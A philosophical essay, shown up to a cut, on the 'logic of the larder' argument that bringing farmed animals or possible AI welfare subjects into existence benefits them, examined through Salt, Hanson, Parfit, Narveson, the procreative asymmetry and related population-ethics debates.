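# Is Being Created a Benefit? The "Logic of the Larder" Argument for Farmed Animals and for AI

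## The argument for farmed animals and its version for AI

The larder argument is an old defence of raising animals for food. Its defenders argue that a farmed pig exists only because people eat pork, so the pig benefits from the practice, or at least has no complaint against it. Henry Salt, an English vegetarian and campaigner against cruelty, mockingly named this the "logic of the larder" in 1914. Philosophers now discuss it as a problem in population ethics, the study of when it is good or bad to bring someone into existence. A similar argument can be made about AI systems, which companies build because they are useful. If such a system could have a good or bad life, its makers could defend using it on the grounds that it would otherwise have had no life at all.

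Suppose a farmer raises a pig because her neighbours buy bacon. The pig has a field, company and plenty to eat, and after six months the farmer kills it quickly. A visitor objects to the killing. The farmer replies that nobody would have kept the pig into old age. If her neighbours had given up bacon, she would have planted barley and the pig would never have lived. Now suppose a firm trains an AI system to handle insurance claims and runs it for as long as customers pay. Suppose also that the system enjoys the work, which is a large assumption. A critic objects that the firm works the system without rest and will delete it when a better one comes along. The firm can reply, as the farmer did, that without paying customers nobody would have trained the system.

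Here are the steps, with the AI version beside the original.

| Step | Farmed animal | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The animal exists only because people mean to use it. | The system exists only because people mean to use it. |
| 2 | Its life has more good than bad in it. | The system is a welfare subject, and its life has more good than bad in it. |
| 3 | To give an animal such a life is to benefit it. | To give an AI system such a life is to benefit it. |
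| 4 | So the practice is good for the animal, or at least gives it no complaint. | So the practice is good for the system, or at least gives it no complaint. |

A welfare subject is a being for whom things can go well or badly, such as a pig. A tractor is not one, because its condition matters only to the people who depend on it. A life worth living contains more good than bad for the one who lives it, so the pork and the farmer's income do not count towards it. The total covers the whole life, so a life can include long stretches of misery and still be worth living. Nobody can measure welfare exactly, but by this definition a life with 100 units of good and 90 of bad would be worth living.

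The AI column has an extra condition in step 2, and researchers dispute whether any AI system meets it or will. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues only for a "realistic possibility" that some systems will be welfare subjects by about 2035, either because they are conscious or because they have robust agency, meaning certain developed forms of planning, reasoning and choosing actions. Each route needs a moral claim (that the capacity is enough to make a being matter) and a factual one (that computations of some kind produce the capacity and will exist in AI systems soon), and one can doubt either. The paper also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks conscious AI is far off and perhaps impossible, though he would not dismiss it. The larder argument therefore applies to an AI system only if it is a welfare subject. Otherwise, its makers have neither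 benefited nor wronged it. The paper takes no position on how people should treat AI systems that do turn out to be welfare subjects, but it recommends thinking about this early because people could come to use more AI systems than animals, and the numbers could grow faster.

Step 1 is, if anything, truer of AI than of pigs. Pigs have wild relatives that live without any farmer, whereas a commercial AI system exists entirely because somebody expected it to be useful. But step 1 connects the being's existence only with some use of it. The demand for bacon explains why the pig exists but not why its sty is filthy, since the farmer could have paid to clean the sty and still sold the bacon. Similarly, customers' demand for claims handling may explain why the AI system exists without explaining every condition under which the firm runs it.

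Step 4 contains two conclusions. On the benefit version, the good life that a pig receives counts in favour of creating it. If so, people who give up pork are withholding something good, and so is a firm that cancels its plans for a contented AI system. On the more modest no-complaint version, a farmer does not wrong a pig by creating and using it if the pig's life is worth living. This version does not need step 3, but it does need a principle on which a being whose life is worth living has no grievance against an act that it owes its existence to. It leaves open whether anyone should breed pigs, and third parties, such as neighbours downstream of the slurry, may still have complaints.

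An objection can defeat one version of the argument but not the other. If coming into existence cannot benefit anyone, because there is no earlier condition that it improves on, then step 3 is false and the benefit version fails. The no-complaint version survives and may even be stronger, since a pig that is no better off for existing is no worse off either. The no-complaint version fails, however, if one person can wrong another without leaving them worse off. For example, a man might father a daughter in order to sell her labour, and give her an otherwise happy life. Even if he wrongs her, her life may be good for her, so the benefit version could still be true.

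### From Hutcheson to Leslie Stephen

The Scottish moral philosopher Francis Hutcheson set out much of this reasoning in his *Short Introduction to Moral Philosophy*. The economist Daniel Klein has reprinted the passage from the 1747 English text at Econlib. Hutcheson argues that gentle animals would die of hunger, cold or predators without human care, and that people could not provide this care without the animals' work. The animals therefore "make a compensation by their labours", and those unfit for labour give milk, wool or hair instead. He then defends killing animals for meat where people would otherwise starve, adding that quick slaughter hurts less than a natural death. Finally, he makes the larder argument itself. If people could not use animals in this way, he writes, far fewer of them would "come into life or be preserved in it", and those few would live in more danger and misery.

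The passage makes two comparisons. Most of it compares an animal under human protection with the same kind of animal exposed to wolves, which is an ordinary comparison between a better life and a worse one. The remark about numbers compares animals that live with animals that never do. Hutcheson does not rely much on this second comparison. He allows that the interest of "the whole animal system" would favour more human beings, even if that meant fewer animals, because creatures with reason are capable of higher happiness. He still condemns useless cruelty. Someone who makes the argument for AI can use only the comparison between a life and no life, because there are no wild AI systems for a firm to rescue from hunger and cold.

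Jeremy Bentham's 1789 version is closer to the no-complaint form. He held that painless killing could be good overall, since it benefits the people who eat the animal and does the animal no harm. He was defending the killing of animals that already exist, and he did not need to suppose that they should be glad to have been born.

The Victorian defenders did suppose something like that. In *Natural Rights* (1895), the philosopher D. G. Ritchie answered Salt's *Animals' Rights* (1892). Ritchie wrote that others had already "well said" that there would be no pigs if all the world were Jewish. He then asked whether, if all the world were vegetarian, there would be any sheep or cattle "well cared for, and guarded against starvation". The critic and philosopher Leslie Stephen made the same point in *Social Rights and Duties* (1896). He thought the argument from humanity was the weakest argument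 for vegetarianism because "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon."

Stephen's sentence is the shortest statement of the benefit version, but it is unclear which pig he means. A pig that already exists gains nothing from continuing demand for bacon, and might be spared if demand collapsed. Pigs whose existence depends on future demand do not exist yet, so they have no interest in anything.

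### Salt's replies

Salt (1896) answered Ritchie and Stephen together in *The Philosopher and the Pig*, a short Christmas piece for *The Vegetarian* in which the pig speaks for itself. The pig says that nobody consulted it before it was born, and that it did not "purchase life on condition of my own butchery". It says the philosopher first decided to eat it and then looked for a moral reason. It also objects that its housing and food are filthy and its death barbarous, all for the philosopher's sake. Salt then adds, in his own voice, that nobody can show that being born is an advantage to the pig. Later writers have developed this objection about existence and non-existence at length.

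The philosopher's motive is indeed greed, but a greedy man can still confer a benefit, and the farmer in the example never claimed to be raising pigs out of charity. The complaint about filthy housing is more serious because it puts step 2 in doubt, since a pig kept in such conditions may not have a life worth living. But a defender can limit the argument to well-kept pigs, as Ritchie's wording already did. Only the remark about purchase challenges the structure of the argument. Hutcheson's animals "compensate" people for their care, which suggests terms that two parties could have accepted, but no one can make terms with a pig before it exists.

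The most far-reaching objection is that the argument proves too much. Salt made it in 1914 in *The Humanities of Diet*, the book in which he coined the phrase "logic of the larder". If the argument justifies eating animals, he wrote, then it "must equally justify all breeding of animals for profit or pastime", so long as their life is fairly happy. It must also apply to human beings.

*A Metaphysic of the Larder* (Salt, 1923) describes real uses of the argument. In a House of Commons debate on pigeon-shooting in 1883, Sir Herbert Maxwell argued that a "blue rock", a kind of pigeon, would rather live and be shot at than not live at all. Fox-hunters told the public that the fox had a strong interest in fox-hunting, and vivisectors made the same plea for the guinea pigs they bred for experiments. Salt's immediate target was Dean Inge, a clergyman and essayist who had repeated Stephen's joke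 about the pig while calling it barbarous to kill animals for pleasure. Salt replied that the defenders of field sports relied on the same reasoning that Inge used for pork. Someone who accepts it in one case needs a reason to refuse it in the other, and Inge had not given one. Salt also put the Dean's remark into verse in *The Cry of the Might Have Been*, where a chorus of "Pigs Unborn" reproaches the vegetarian for robbing them of their birthright to live in muck and be slaughtered.

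Rachel Robison-Greene, in a 2022 piece for the Prindle Institute, makes the human half of the objection with the example of slavery, where the same reasoning seems to justify bringing people into existence in order to sell them. She overstates the consequence, writing as if the argument favoured creating a being and mistreating it horribly over not creating it at all. Step 2 excludes lives that are bad on balance, and Salt was careful to speak only of fairly happy ones.

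Suppose an owner inflicts 90 units of misery, for his own amusement, on a slave whose life would contain 100 units of good. The life is worth living, so all four steps hold, just as they would under a kind owner. On the benefit version, the cruel owner is therefore a benefactor, though a lesser one than the kind owner, and that is still hard to accept.

A defender can narrow the argument so that it excuses only the treatment that the being's existence depended on. The slave would have existed without the owner's amusements, so the argument would no longer excuse them. This version is better, and it fits what step 1 establishes. But an owner can meet the new condition merely by being unwilling to breed slaves on gentler terms, so the narrowed argument excuses more treatment the worse the owner's character is.

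Another defence is to accept the argument for animals but reject it for people. Robison-Greene describes a version in which breeding human beings for slavery is indefensible, while raising animals for slaughter is not, because human beings develop identities and have a sense of their own past. This may be right, but it adds a fifth premise, and anyone who makes this defence concedes that giving a being a life worth living that it would not otherwise have had is not always enough to excuse what its maker does with it. The added premise is also hard to use in defence of the AI version. Long and colleagues think an AI system might come to matter morally by either of two routes, one of which is robust agency, including planning and reasoning. An AI system that mattered for that reason could well have a conception of itself and its future, which would make it more like a human slave than a farmed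 animal in the respect this defence relies on.

### Robin Hanson on meat and on emulated minds

Other defenders accept the argument's implications. The clearest modern case is the economist Robin Hanson, who argues in *Why Meat is Moral, and Veggies are Immoral* (2002) that buying meat can hardly hurt the animal it came from, which is already dead. Nor does it shorten the life of any animal now on a farm, because farmers kill nearly all their grown animals whatever the demand. Demand does affect how many new animals they raise. A shopper who buys less meat buys more of some other food, so there are fewer pig farms and more asparagus farms on roughly the same land, and no extra wilderness. The choice is then between pigs that live for a while before slaughter and asparagus plants, which have little moral worth. Hanson concludes that if the pigs' lives are worth living, buying pork does good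 and buying asparagus is, by comparison, bad.

This is the benefit version taken to its full conclusion, and it depends mostly on the claim about the pigs' lives. Hanson counts a life as worth living if the animal gets value out of being alive and is not in a state like severe torture, in which it would rather be dead. He thinks most farm animals meet this standard because they prefer living to dying and "do not want to commit suicide". This is weak evidence, because a pig has no idea of suicide and little means of committing it, and natural selection would produce an aversion to death in a miserable animal as readily as in a happy one. A wish to go on living also concerns only the future, so an animal may reasonably want its remaining months even if the bad in its whole life outweighs the good. Hanson's only reply to readers who think that farm animals live as if under torture is that they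 should visit a farm. He thinks it is kind to pay a little more for meat from animals that lived better, but he denies that it is cruel not to.

Like Hanson, the philosopher Peter Singer came round to the argument. He agreed with Salt in *Animal Liberation* (1975) but changed his mind while writing *Practical Ethics*. People who try to work out how to do the most good still discuss the argument. The EA Forum's *Logic of the larder*, a reference entry last revised in 2023, includes Hanson's essay in its reading list and gives three usual replies. These are that many animals in factory farms have lives with more bad than good in them, that farming displaces an even greater number of wild animals, and that there are cheaper ways to improve the world. All three replies grant step 3, that adding good lives would be a gain, but dispute whether meat-eating adds them or is a sensible way to do it.

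Hanson has also written for decades about "ems" (emulations), software copies of particular human brains that could work for wages and that their owners could duplicate cheaply. His view of them comes close to the larder argument, though he does not simply repeat the case for meat. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) predicts that evolution among such minds would leave most of them valuing life "even when life is hard or short", which is a forecast about something like step 2.

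A 2010 post by Hanson, quoted at some length in the blog entry *Hanson: Who should exist? And who pays?* (2010), goes further. Hanson imagines competing factories that can make creatures to almost any design. He proposes that "Creature X should exist if it wants to exist" and can pay for itself, where wanting to exist means that it would want to if it existed. He thinks a factory might recover its costs through slavery or debt, among other ways. When some libertarians told him that no person should be born with debts or physical restraints, he answered that this might be an "arrogant presumption that our ways must be best". His rule combines the usefulness in step 1 with a life that the creature would want, and concludes that the creature should exist. This is a larder argument for manufactured minds, though not by that name, and it extends to Salt's human case.

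His other remarks on ems are more guarded. *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book about advanced AI, quotes Hanson on people who would rather prolong the present industrial era than see an em era begin. He reminds them that the em era might hold "far more creatures who consider their lives worth living", but grants that they may be right that rejecting it is true to their deepest values. In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), he rated futures from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). He gave 2 to humanity continuing without AI until it died out naturally, and 5 to reaching the em stage, because ems would bring a decent chance of continuing further. He said nothing there about any benefit to the ems.

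Writers disagree about whether ems would have good lives. Hanson expects them to earn near-subsistence wages and work most of the time, but argues that they need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness. A hostile review of his book, also at Econlib (2016), objects that he greatly overstates the quality of such lives. Hanson points out that nearly all animals and most humans in history have lived near subsistence, and the reviewer answers that this would not comfort any middle-class parent whose own child faced that fate. According to the reading-group post's summary, Bostrom thinks that AI minds might be much like slaves, perhaps selected for liking it, and that it is not obvious whether emulations would be happy working all the time.

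The possible gains for AI are also much larger than those for a pig. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggests that mass-produced digital minds could derive vast collective benefits, which would make step 2 easy to satisfy. But the paper also suggests that this capacity to benefit could give the minds "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence", which they would have on everyone else, including their makers.

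## Can being brought into existence be a benefit?

According to step 3 of the larder argument, giving a pig or an AI system a life worth living benefits it. In *A Metaphysic of the Larder*, Salt argued that this claim rests on a confused attempt to compare existence with non-existence. An animal that exists can be happy or unhappy, but "of non-existence we can predicate nothing", so he saw nothing to compare the animal's life with. He concluded that a breeder cannot claim gratitude from his animals. In a more recent journal article, Heikkinen notes that people who deny that coming into existence is a benefit need not accept the larder argument.

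In *Benevolence to the Non-Existent*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Salt (1928) repeated the charge against Arthur Conan Doyle, who had written that, from the animals' point of view, it was presumably better to die violently than never to have existed. Salt replied that there is "no such thing as a non-existent animal", and so no point of view for Conan Doyle to speak from. But he allowed that an animal, once born, might consider itself fortunate to have lived and been slaughtered rather than not to have lived at all. This concedes more than he seems to have noticed, because an existing animal that can sensibly think itself fortunate in this way is making the comparison that Salt called absurd.

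Salt also appealed to the Roman poet Lucretius, who asked what harm it would have done us never to have been born. Presumably it would have done none. But Leslie Stephen's remark about the pig and the demand for bacon depends on being born doing the pig some good, and Lucretius's question doesn't settle whether it does.

Philosophers have since turned the objection into a proper argument. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, quote a version by the philosopher John Broome, which runs as follows when applied to a pig:

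1. Suppose it is better for the pig to live than never to have existed.
2. Then, if the pig had never existed, that would have been worse for it.
3. But if the pig had never existed, there would have been no pig for this to be worse for.
4. So it cannot be better for the pig to live than never to have existed.

A vet who cures a sick pig benefits it by leaving it better off than it would have been without her. This comparison is hard to make when the supposed benefit is being brought into existence. In 1967 the philosopher Jan Narveson asked whom a happy newborn child is supposed to be happier than. It cannot be the child before he was born, because he did not exist then, and there is nobody else to compare him with.

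One way around the argument is to assign zero welfare to a pig that is never created. Creating a pig whose life would contain 40 more units of good than of bad would then be a gain of 40. The philosopher Melinda Roberts has defended a view of this kind. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that only a being that exists can have a level of welfare, even a level of zero. A pig at zero is an existing pig whose goods and bads cancel out. Bykvist, in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, likewise holds that nothing has any value for you if you do not exist, "not even neutral value". The two more promising replies do not assign a welfare level to the pig that is never created.

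### Good for the pig, though not better

Parfit (1984), in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, accepts that never existing would not have been worse for anyone, but argues that being brought into existence could still be a benefit. His argument, which is about people, starts from judgements we already make about parts of a life. A man dying in pain may decide that his remaining days would be worse than nothing. He can decide this by considering whether he wants to go through what lies ahead, without imagining what being dead is like. Parfit thinks that if part of a life can be better or worse than nothing in this sense, so can a whole life.

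One might object that we benefit someone only if we make him better off than he would otherwise have been at that time. Parfit calls this the Two-State Requirement and tests it on cases of saving a life. Suppose a vet revives a dying piglet. It is very hard to believe that the vet has not benefited the piglet, but the requirement allows this benefit only if being dead counts as a state in which the piglet would have been worse off. If being dead counts, it is hard to see why never existing should not count too.

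The objector can adopt a weaker rule instead, the Full Comparative Requirement, on which we benefit someone only if we do what is better for him. Saving a life can meet this requirement, since dying may be worse for the piglet even though it leaves no piglet in a worse condition, but creating a life still cannot. Parfit replies that creation may be an exception, and an understandable one, because it is the only case in which the alternative would not have been worse for the one who benefits. He also asks whether, if it benefited him to have his life saved just after it started, he must deny that it benefited him to have it started.

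I think this last point is suggestive but not decisive. The revived piglet has two possible lives, one long and one a few minutes long, and we can compare its welfare in the two. A piglet that has not been conceived has one possible life and no other to compare it with. Someone who thinks that a benefit requires such a comparison can say that the vet benefits the piglet and the breeder does not, however close together in time they act. Parfit claims only that it is defensible to believe that being brought into existence can be a benefit. In his view, citing a general rule about benefits does not refute this belief, because the dispute is about whether the rule has an exception here.

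On Parfit's view, creating the pig can be good for it without being better for it than something else. Such a noncomparative benefit can still be large or small. Parfit imagines Jack, whose depression leaves his life only just worth living, and Jill, whose life is well worth living. Causing Jack to exist was good for him, but much less good than causing Jill to exist was for her. McMahan (2013) agrees, and calls an act of creation a benefit or a harm depending on whether the life is good or bad for the person who lives it. Neither writer has to say that anything bad happens to people who never exist. So the "Pigs Unborn" in Salt's verses would have no grievance against the vegetarian, even if every living pig had reason to be glad it was born.

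### Better for a pig that exists

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think Parfit gave up the word "better" too easily. They dispute the step from the first line of Broome's argument to the second. When we say that one outcome is better for a pig than another, we are relating the two outcomes and the pig, and all three must exist for the relation to hold. Outcomes are abstract, and on their view an outcome can exist as a possibility even if it never comes about. The pig is concrete and exists only if it lives. So if the pig lives, all three exist, and it can be true that living is better for the pig than never existing. If the pig had never lived, it would not have existed, and nothing would have been better or worse for it.

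For the pig in the sty, never having existed *is* worse than existing, but it does not follow that it *would have been* worse for the pig had the sty stayed empty. We reason about preferences in the same way. A farmer can prefer the world as it is to one in which she was never born, although she would have had no preferences in that other world. The philosopher Nils Holtug has defended a similar position.

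A pig that never exists has no welfare, so it is unclear how existing could be better for it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest imagining the pig's guardian angel, who cares only about the pig. The angel would prefer that the pig exist if its welfare would be +40, and that it not exist if its welfare would be -40. They admit the test may be circular. If preferring something for the pig's sake just means preferring what is better for the pig, the test cannot explain what "better for" means, though it may still help us apply the phrase.

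They also consider the objection that existing cannot be better or worse for a pig than not existing, because what matters to the pig is that an outcome comes about, and these two outcomes cannot both come about. They answer that the same is true of any two incompatible outcomes, so the objection would rule out nearly every comparison of value, even the claim that it is better for a pig to be well than ill.

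The angel test also helps identify which pig gains from the demand for bacon, which Stephen left unclear. An angel exists only if it has a pig to look after. If the farmer breeds a pig, its angel can be pleased that she did, but if she plants barley instead, there is no angel to be disappointed. So even this reply, which concedes more to the larder argument than the other one does, does not imply that vegetarians deprive pigs of anything.

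### The case against both replies

The philosopher Tatjana Visak rejects the idea that an animal benefits from coming into existence. In *Killing Happy Animals*, she compares two versions of utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about as much welfare as we can. One counts the welfare of every being that an act would create. The other, which she favours, counts only the welfare of beings who exist or will exist whatever we do.

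People on her side of the dispute can answer both replies. Against Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, they can insist that an outcome is better for a pig only if the pig has more welfare in it. A pig that never exists has no level of welfare for +40 to exceed, and an angel's preferences do not supply one. Against Parfit and McMahan, they can grant that the pig's life is good for the pig but deny that creating the pig benefited it. They can say that benefiting somebody, in the sense that matters when we decide what to do, means leaving them better off, and that the breeder did not leave the pig better off.

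I think much of this disagreement is about what to call a benefit. Everyone can agree that the pig's life is at +40, that the pig may be glad of it, and that nobody would have missed out if the farmer had grown barley instead. They still need to settle whether the +40 gives the farmer any reason to breed the pig, and a definition of "benefit" cannot settle that. People who accept the procreative asymmetry (the view that we have reason not to create a life that would be bad, but no reason to create one because it would be good) can agree that the pig benefits and still deny that the farmer had such a reason.

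### Lives at +40 and at -40

Salt's objection has a more serious problem. Suppose the farmer's next litter will inherit a bone disease, and each piglet will live a short, painful life at -40. We want to say that breeding them is bad for them. But if a life at +40 is no benefit because there is nothing to compare it with, then a life at -40 is no harm for the same reason. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that Broome's argument works just as well with "worse" in place of "better". *It's Good To Create Happy People*, a blog post, makes the point with a machine that spawns babies over a furnace. The babies would not otherwise have existed, so by this reasoning the machine leaves none of them worse off.

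Some philosophers accept this. David Heyd holds that if value depends on effects on people, existence cannot be worse for someone than non-existence. But suppose a firm could train its claims-handling system in two ways. One would produce a welfare subject with a welfare level of +40, and the other, which is slightly cheaper, would produce a different subject at -40. Everybody else would be equally well off either way. If existence is never better or worse for someone than non-existence, neither outcome is better for either system. If we add that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, we cannot say that the firm should prefer the contented system to the wretched one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz use a similar case about future generations and report that most philosophers respond to such cases by giving up the added principle. Parfit rejects a principle of this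 kind in a later paper. He thinks that if extra people are going to exist, it would be better if they were the ones whose lives would be more worth living, even though nobody would be worse off for never existing.

If Salt's defender gives up the principle, she can condemn breeding the diseased litter because it makes the world worse, even though it is not worse for any pig. But by the same reasoning, her opponent can now say that breeding a healthy litter makes the world better. He can no longer claim that the farmer benefited the pigs, but he still has a reason in favour of breeding them, which is what he wanted that claim to provide.

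She might appeal to Salt's remark, in the 1928 letter, that our duties to animals "begin at their birth". Once the sick piglets exist, the farmer does have a duty to relieve their pain, and perhaps to kill them quickly, so she can condemn him if he leaves them to suffer. But that duty does not explain why it was wrong to breed them. If a piglet will suffer for an hour and then die whatever anyone does for it, the farmer could have prevented its suffering only by not breeding it, and on Salt's account he had no duties to it before its birth.

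### Why Singer changed his mind

Singer sided with Salt in 1975 because he thought it was nonsense to speak of benefiting a being that does not exist. He dropped this view in *Practical Ethics* (1979), five years before Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* came out, so the influence presumably came from Parfit's earlier work.

Singer set out the difficulty in a 1990 review of a selection of Salt's writings for The New York Review of Books, citing Parfit's book. He imagined a couple who know that any child they conceive will suffer terribly for six months and then die. If we cannot benefit non-existent beings, Singer argued, then we cannot harm them either, so it would not be bad for the couple to conceive. He was sure that Salt, of all people, would have rejected that conclusion. But if conceiving this child is bad because it harms the child, why isn't conceiving a happy child good because it benefits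 that child?

Singer gave up the belief that logic alone settles the question, but he did not become an enthusiast for the larder argument. He noted in the same review that accepting existence as a benefit also has awkward results, since it suggests that, ecological limits aside, people ought to have as many children as possible so long as the extra lives are good enough. He makes a similar point about happy beings in general in the National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011), and denies that the argument covers factory farms. He also endorsed Visak's book as a challenge to people who think that breeding a new happy animal can make up for killing another.

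### The same result for AI

If Salt's objection works for pigs, it works equally for an AI system that is a welfare subject, and it has the same drawback. A critic who argues that the firm's contented system gained nothing by being created, because it did not exist beforehand, must also accept that the firm does not harm a miserable system by creating it. The no-complaint version would then cover more than its defenders claim, since even a being in constant misery would have no complaint about its creation.

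AI raises a question about when Salt's objection applies, because a firm can shut a system down, store it and start it again a year later. If the same welfare subject wakes up, the objection does not apply, because the restart extends an earlier life. Restarting the system is then more like the vet's reviving the piglet than like breeding a new one. The objection does apply to the first run. It would still apply if the firm had kept the program on disk for years before some change made it a welfare subject, since until then, like the tractor, it had no welfare to improve on.

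A critic who counts the -40 against creating a being but not the +40 in favour therefore needs a reason for treating good and bad lives differently, and the lack of anything to compare them with is not such a reason. *The Logic of the Larder*, a book chapter named after Salt's phrase, tries to give one. It opposes breeding animals for food by proposing a new principle in population ethics, a condition that an outcome must meet to be morally good.

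## What the procreative asymmetry rejects and what it leaves standing

A critic who counts a pig's misery against breeding it, but does not count its happiness in favour, relies on the procreative asymmetry. On this view, if a life would be bad on balance, that is a moral reason not to create it, but if it would be good on balance, that alone is no moral reason for or against creating it. The asymmetry concerns only the reasons that come from the pig's own life, so a farmer may still have other reasons to breed happy pigs, such as feeding hungry neighbours.

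Narveson worked out the idea in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), while defending utilitarianism against the stock objection that it would oblige people to have as many children as possible so long as the children were more happy than miserable. He separated a child's effects on other people from its "direct effects", meaning the child's own happiness or misery. He argued that direct effects can give a couple a duty not to have a child, but never a duty to have one. Looking back on the paper decades later, he wrote that utilitarianism is committed to making people happy but not to making happy people.

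McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, named the view "the Asymmetry". McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, reported that after 27 years he still found it compelling and extraordinarily hard to justify. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, says that most people accept it, or at least most secular people in the West. Philosophers usually state it for persons, but *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* defines a person as any individual with significant moral status, whose welfare and rights can give others moral reasons. A pig or an AI system could in principle meet that definition.

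### Three ways to score a life

The two halves don't settle how to weigh the goods and bads within a single life. Suppose a life contains an amount of good g and an amount of bad b. On the total view, which ranks outcomes by their sum of welfare, the life itself gives a reason of g − b to create it. On the weak asymmetry, it gives g − b if that is negative and zero otherwise, so goods can cancel bads, but a surplus of good gives no reason to create the life. On the strict asymmetry, it gives −b, because goods cannot cancel bads. The strict form still treats goods and bads differently, but McMahan would not call it a version of his Asymmetry, since it gives a reason against creating good lives as well as bad ones.

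Suppose a firm can build either of two AI systems, both welfare subjects. One would handle insurance claims, and its life would contain 60 units of good and 20 of bad. The other would screen violent videos, and its life would contain 20 units of good and 60 of bad. In the table, positive numbers represent reasons to build the system, and negative numbers represent reasons not to.

| View | Reason from the life itself | Claims system (g = 60, b = 20) | Video system (g = 20, b = 60) |
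|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | g − b | +40 | −40 |
| Weak asymmetry | g − b if negative, otherwise 0 | 0 | −40 |
| Strict asymmetry | −b | −20 | −60 |

The benefit version of the larder argument depends on counting the +40, and only the total view counts it. Under both forms of the asymmetry, the maker gets no credit for creating a good life. Even if the claims system would be glad to exist, and Parfit is right that creating it would benefit it, its happiness gives the firm no reason to build it. If the firm cancels the project, it withholds nothing that it had reason to provide for the system's sake, and the same is true of the vegetarian and the pigs. Singer's version of the argument holds that breeding happy animals may make the world better, and Heikkinen (2025), in *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?*, counts its violation of the asymmetry against it.

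The no-complaint version does better. On the weak form, the claims system's life counts neither for nor against building it, so the decision can rest on the gains to other people. If customers would gain 15 units, the firm has a reason of 15 units to build it. On the strict form, the system's 20 units of bad still count in full but its 60 units of good don't count at all, so the same gain leaves the firm 5 units short. Customers would have to gain more than 20 units for the reasons to favour building the system.

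Near the end of his 1967 paper, Narveson predicts that critics will say his view gives people a right to enlarge slave populations for everyone else's benefit. He thinks the charge is false but says he has no room to answer it. It deserves an answer, because the weak asymmetry does seem to support breeding slaves whose lives would be worth living. The effects on the slaves themselves give no reason against it, and the masters' gain gives a reason in favour. Anyone who still thinks that breeding them is wrong, or that building an AI system for the same kind of service is wrong, needs some principle besides the weak asymmetry.

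These sums assume that gains to customers add to the reasons that come from the system's own life. On that assumption, both the weak form and the total view imply that even the video system is worth building if its customers gain more than 40 units. Many people would reject this kind of offsetting, in which goods given to one being justify a harm to another. Offsetting also does not help the no-complaint version, because that version covers only lives worth living, and the video system could complain of its creation however much its customers gained.

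The strict form counts against every life with any bad in it. That includes every pig's life, because no farmer can breed a pig that never feels hunger or fear. An AI system might be an exception. If a firm could build one with 60 units of good and no bad, the strict form would give zero, as the weak form does. Nobody knows whether an engineer could build a welfare subject to which nothing bad can happen, but the idea is not absurd.

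### Complaints need a complainant

Narveson derives both halves of the asymmetry by arguing that breaking a duty requires an actual victim, while keeping one does not. Suppose people have a duty to relieve suffering. A farmer can keep it by relieving her pigs' suffering or by having no suffering pigs. She breaks it only if a pig suffers and she fails to help it. If she breeds the litter with the bone disease, there will be several such pigs. Now suppose people also had a duty to make everyone as happy as possible. A farmer who plants barley instead of raising pigs does not break it, because there is no pig she has left less happy than it might have been.

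McMahan suggested in 1981 that this reasoning requires a complainant, an actual person for whom the act is worse. He also noticed that it conflicts with Narveson's claim that coming into existence is neither a harm nor a benefit. If being created cannot be a harm, the diseased piglets have no complaint and the first half of the asymmetry fails. A critic who bases the asymmetry on complaints therefore has to give up Salt's objection.

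Lamey (2019) proposes a similar requirement in *The Logic of the Larder*, a chapter of *Duty and The Beast* that replies directly to the larder argument. He holds that an outcome can be morally good only if failing to bring it about would be bad for someone. By "morally good" he means that bringing it about is either a duty or admirable beyond duty. If a farmer does not breed happy pigs, this is bad for no pig, so their happiness cannot make it morally good to breed them. But breeding the diseased litter is bad for the piglets, so avoiding it can be morally good, as the asymmetry requires.

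Lamey thinks the larder argument's recent support comes from the idea that the best state of affairs is the one with the most welfare. If his principle is true, that idea is false and the argument loses this support. But the "someone" in the principle can be a customer. If the neighbours would go hungry without pork, failing to raise pigs would be bad for them, so the farmer can still do good by feeding them. An act can also be permissible without being a duty or admirable, so the principle defeats the benefit version of the argument but not the no-complaint version. A drawback of the principle is that it implies nobody does anything admirable by creating a being purely so that it can enjoy a wonderful life.

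A critic who appeals to complaints to defeat the benefit version accepts the main premise of the no-complaint version, that every wrong must wrong some particular individual. Heikkinen observes that the asymmetry follows naturally from this premise. A miserable pig has a complaint against the farmer, but a happy pig that the farmer never bred does not exist to have one. Podgorski relies on the same idea in *The Diner's Defence*, a recent argument that diners may eat certain kinds of meat because the animals have lives worth living and would not exist without the demand.

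She could try to take it back by questioning what counts as a complaint. Narveson's examples are children who would be miserable on the whole, such as a child with a lifelong painful disease, but he states a duty to relieve suffering wherever it exists. The claims system would also suffer 20 units, which the firm could have prevented by not building it. If any preventable suffering grounds a complaint, then every pig has one, and Narveson's reasoning leads to the strict form. To reach the weak form, we have to add that a being with enough good in its life has no complaint about the bad that comes with it. That added premise is close to what the no-complaint version was meant to show.

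Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, raises a different difficulty. Suppose you must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. Creating J is surely the less terrible choice. Suppose also that only people who actually live at some time have complaints. If you create J, only J has a complaint, so you should have created K, and if you create K, you should have created J. Whichever you choose, your act will be wrong and the alternative would have been right. Frick thinks that whether an act is right cannot depend in this way on whether you perform it. Spencer (2021), in *The procreative asymmetry and the impossibility of elusive permission*, tries to repair the approach with a version on which a permissible act is still permissible on the supposition that you perform it.

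### Reasons that depend on the being's existence

Frick (2020) defends the asymmetry in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*. Most rivals of the total view restrict whose welfare counts, some to people who exist now and others to people who will exist whatever we do. Frick thinks these views fail because they don't question how welfare counts. They share the total view's assumption that, if a being's welfare matters at all, we have a reason to bring about the state of affairs in which it has that welfare. Frick instead holds that our reasons to confer welfare on a being are conditional on its existence.

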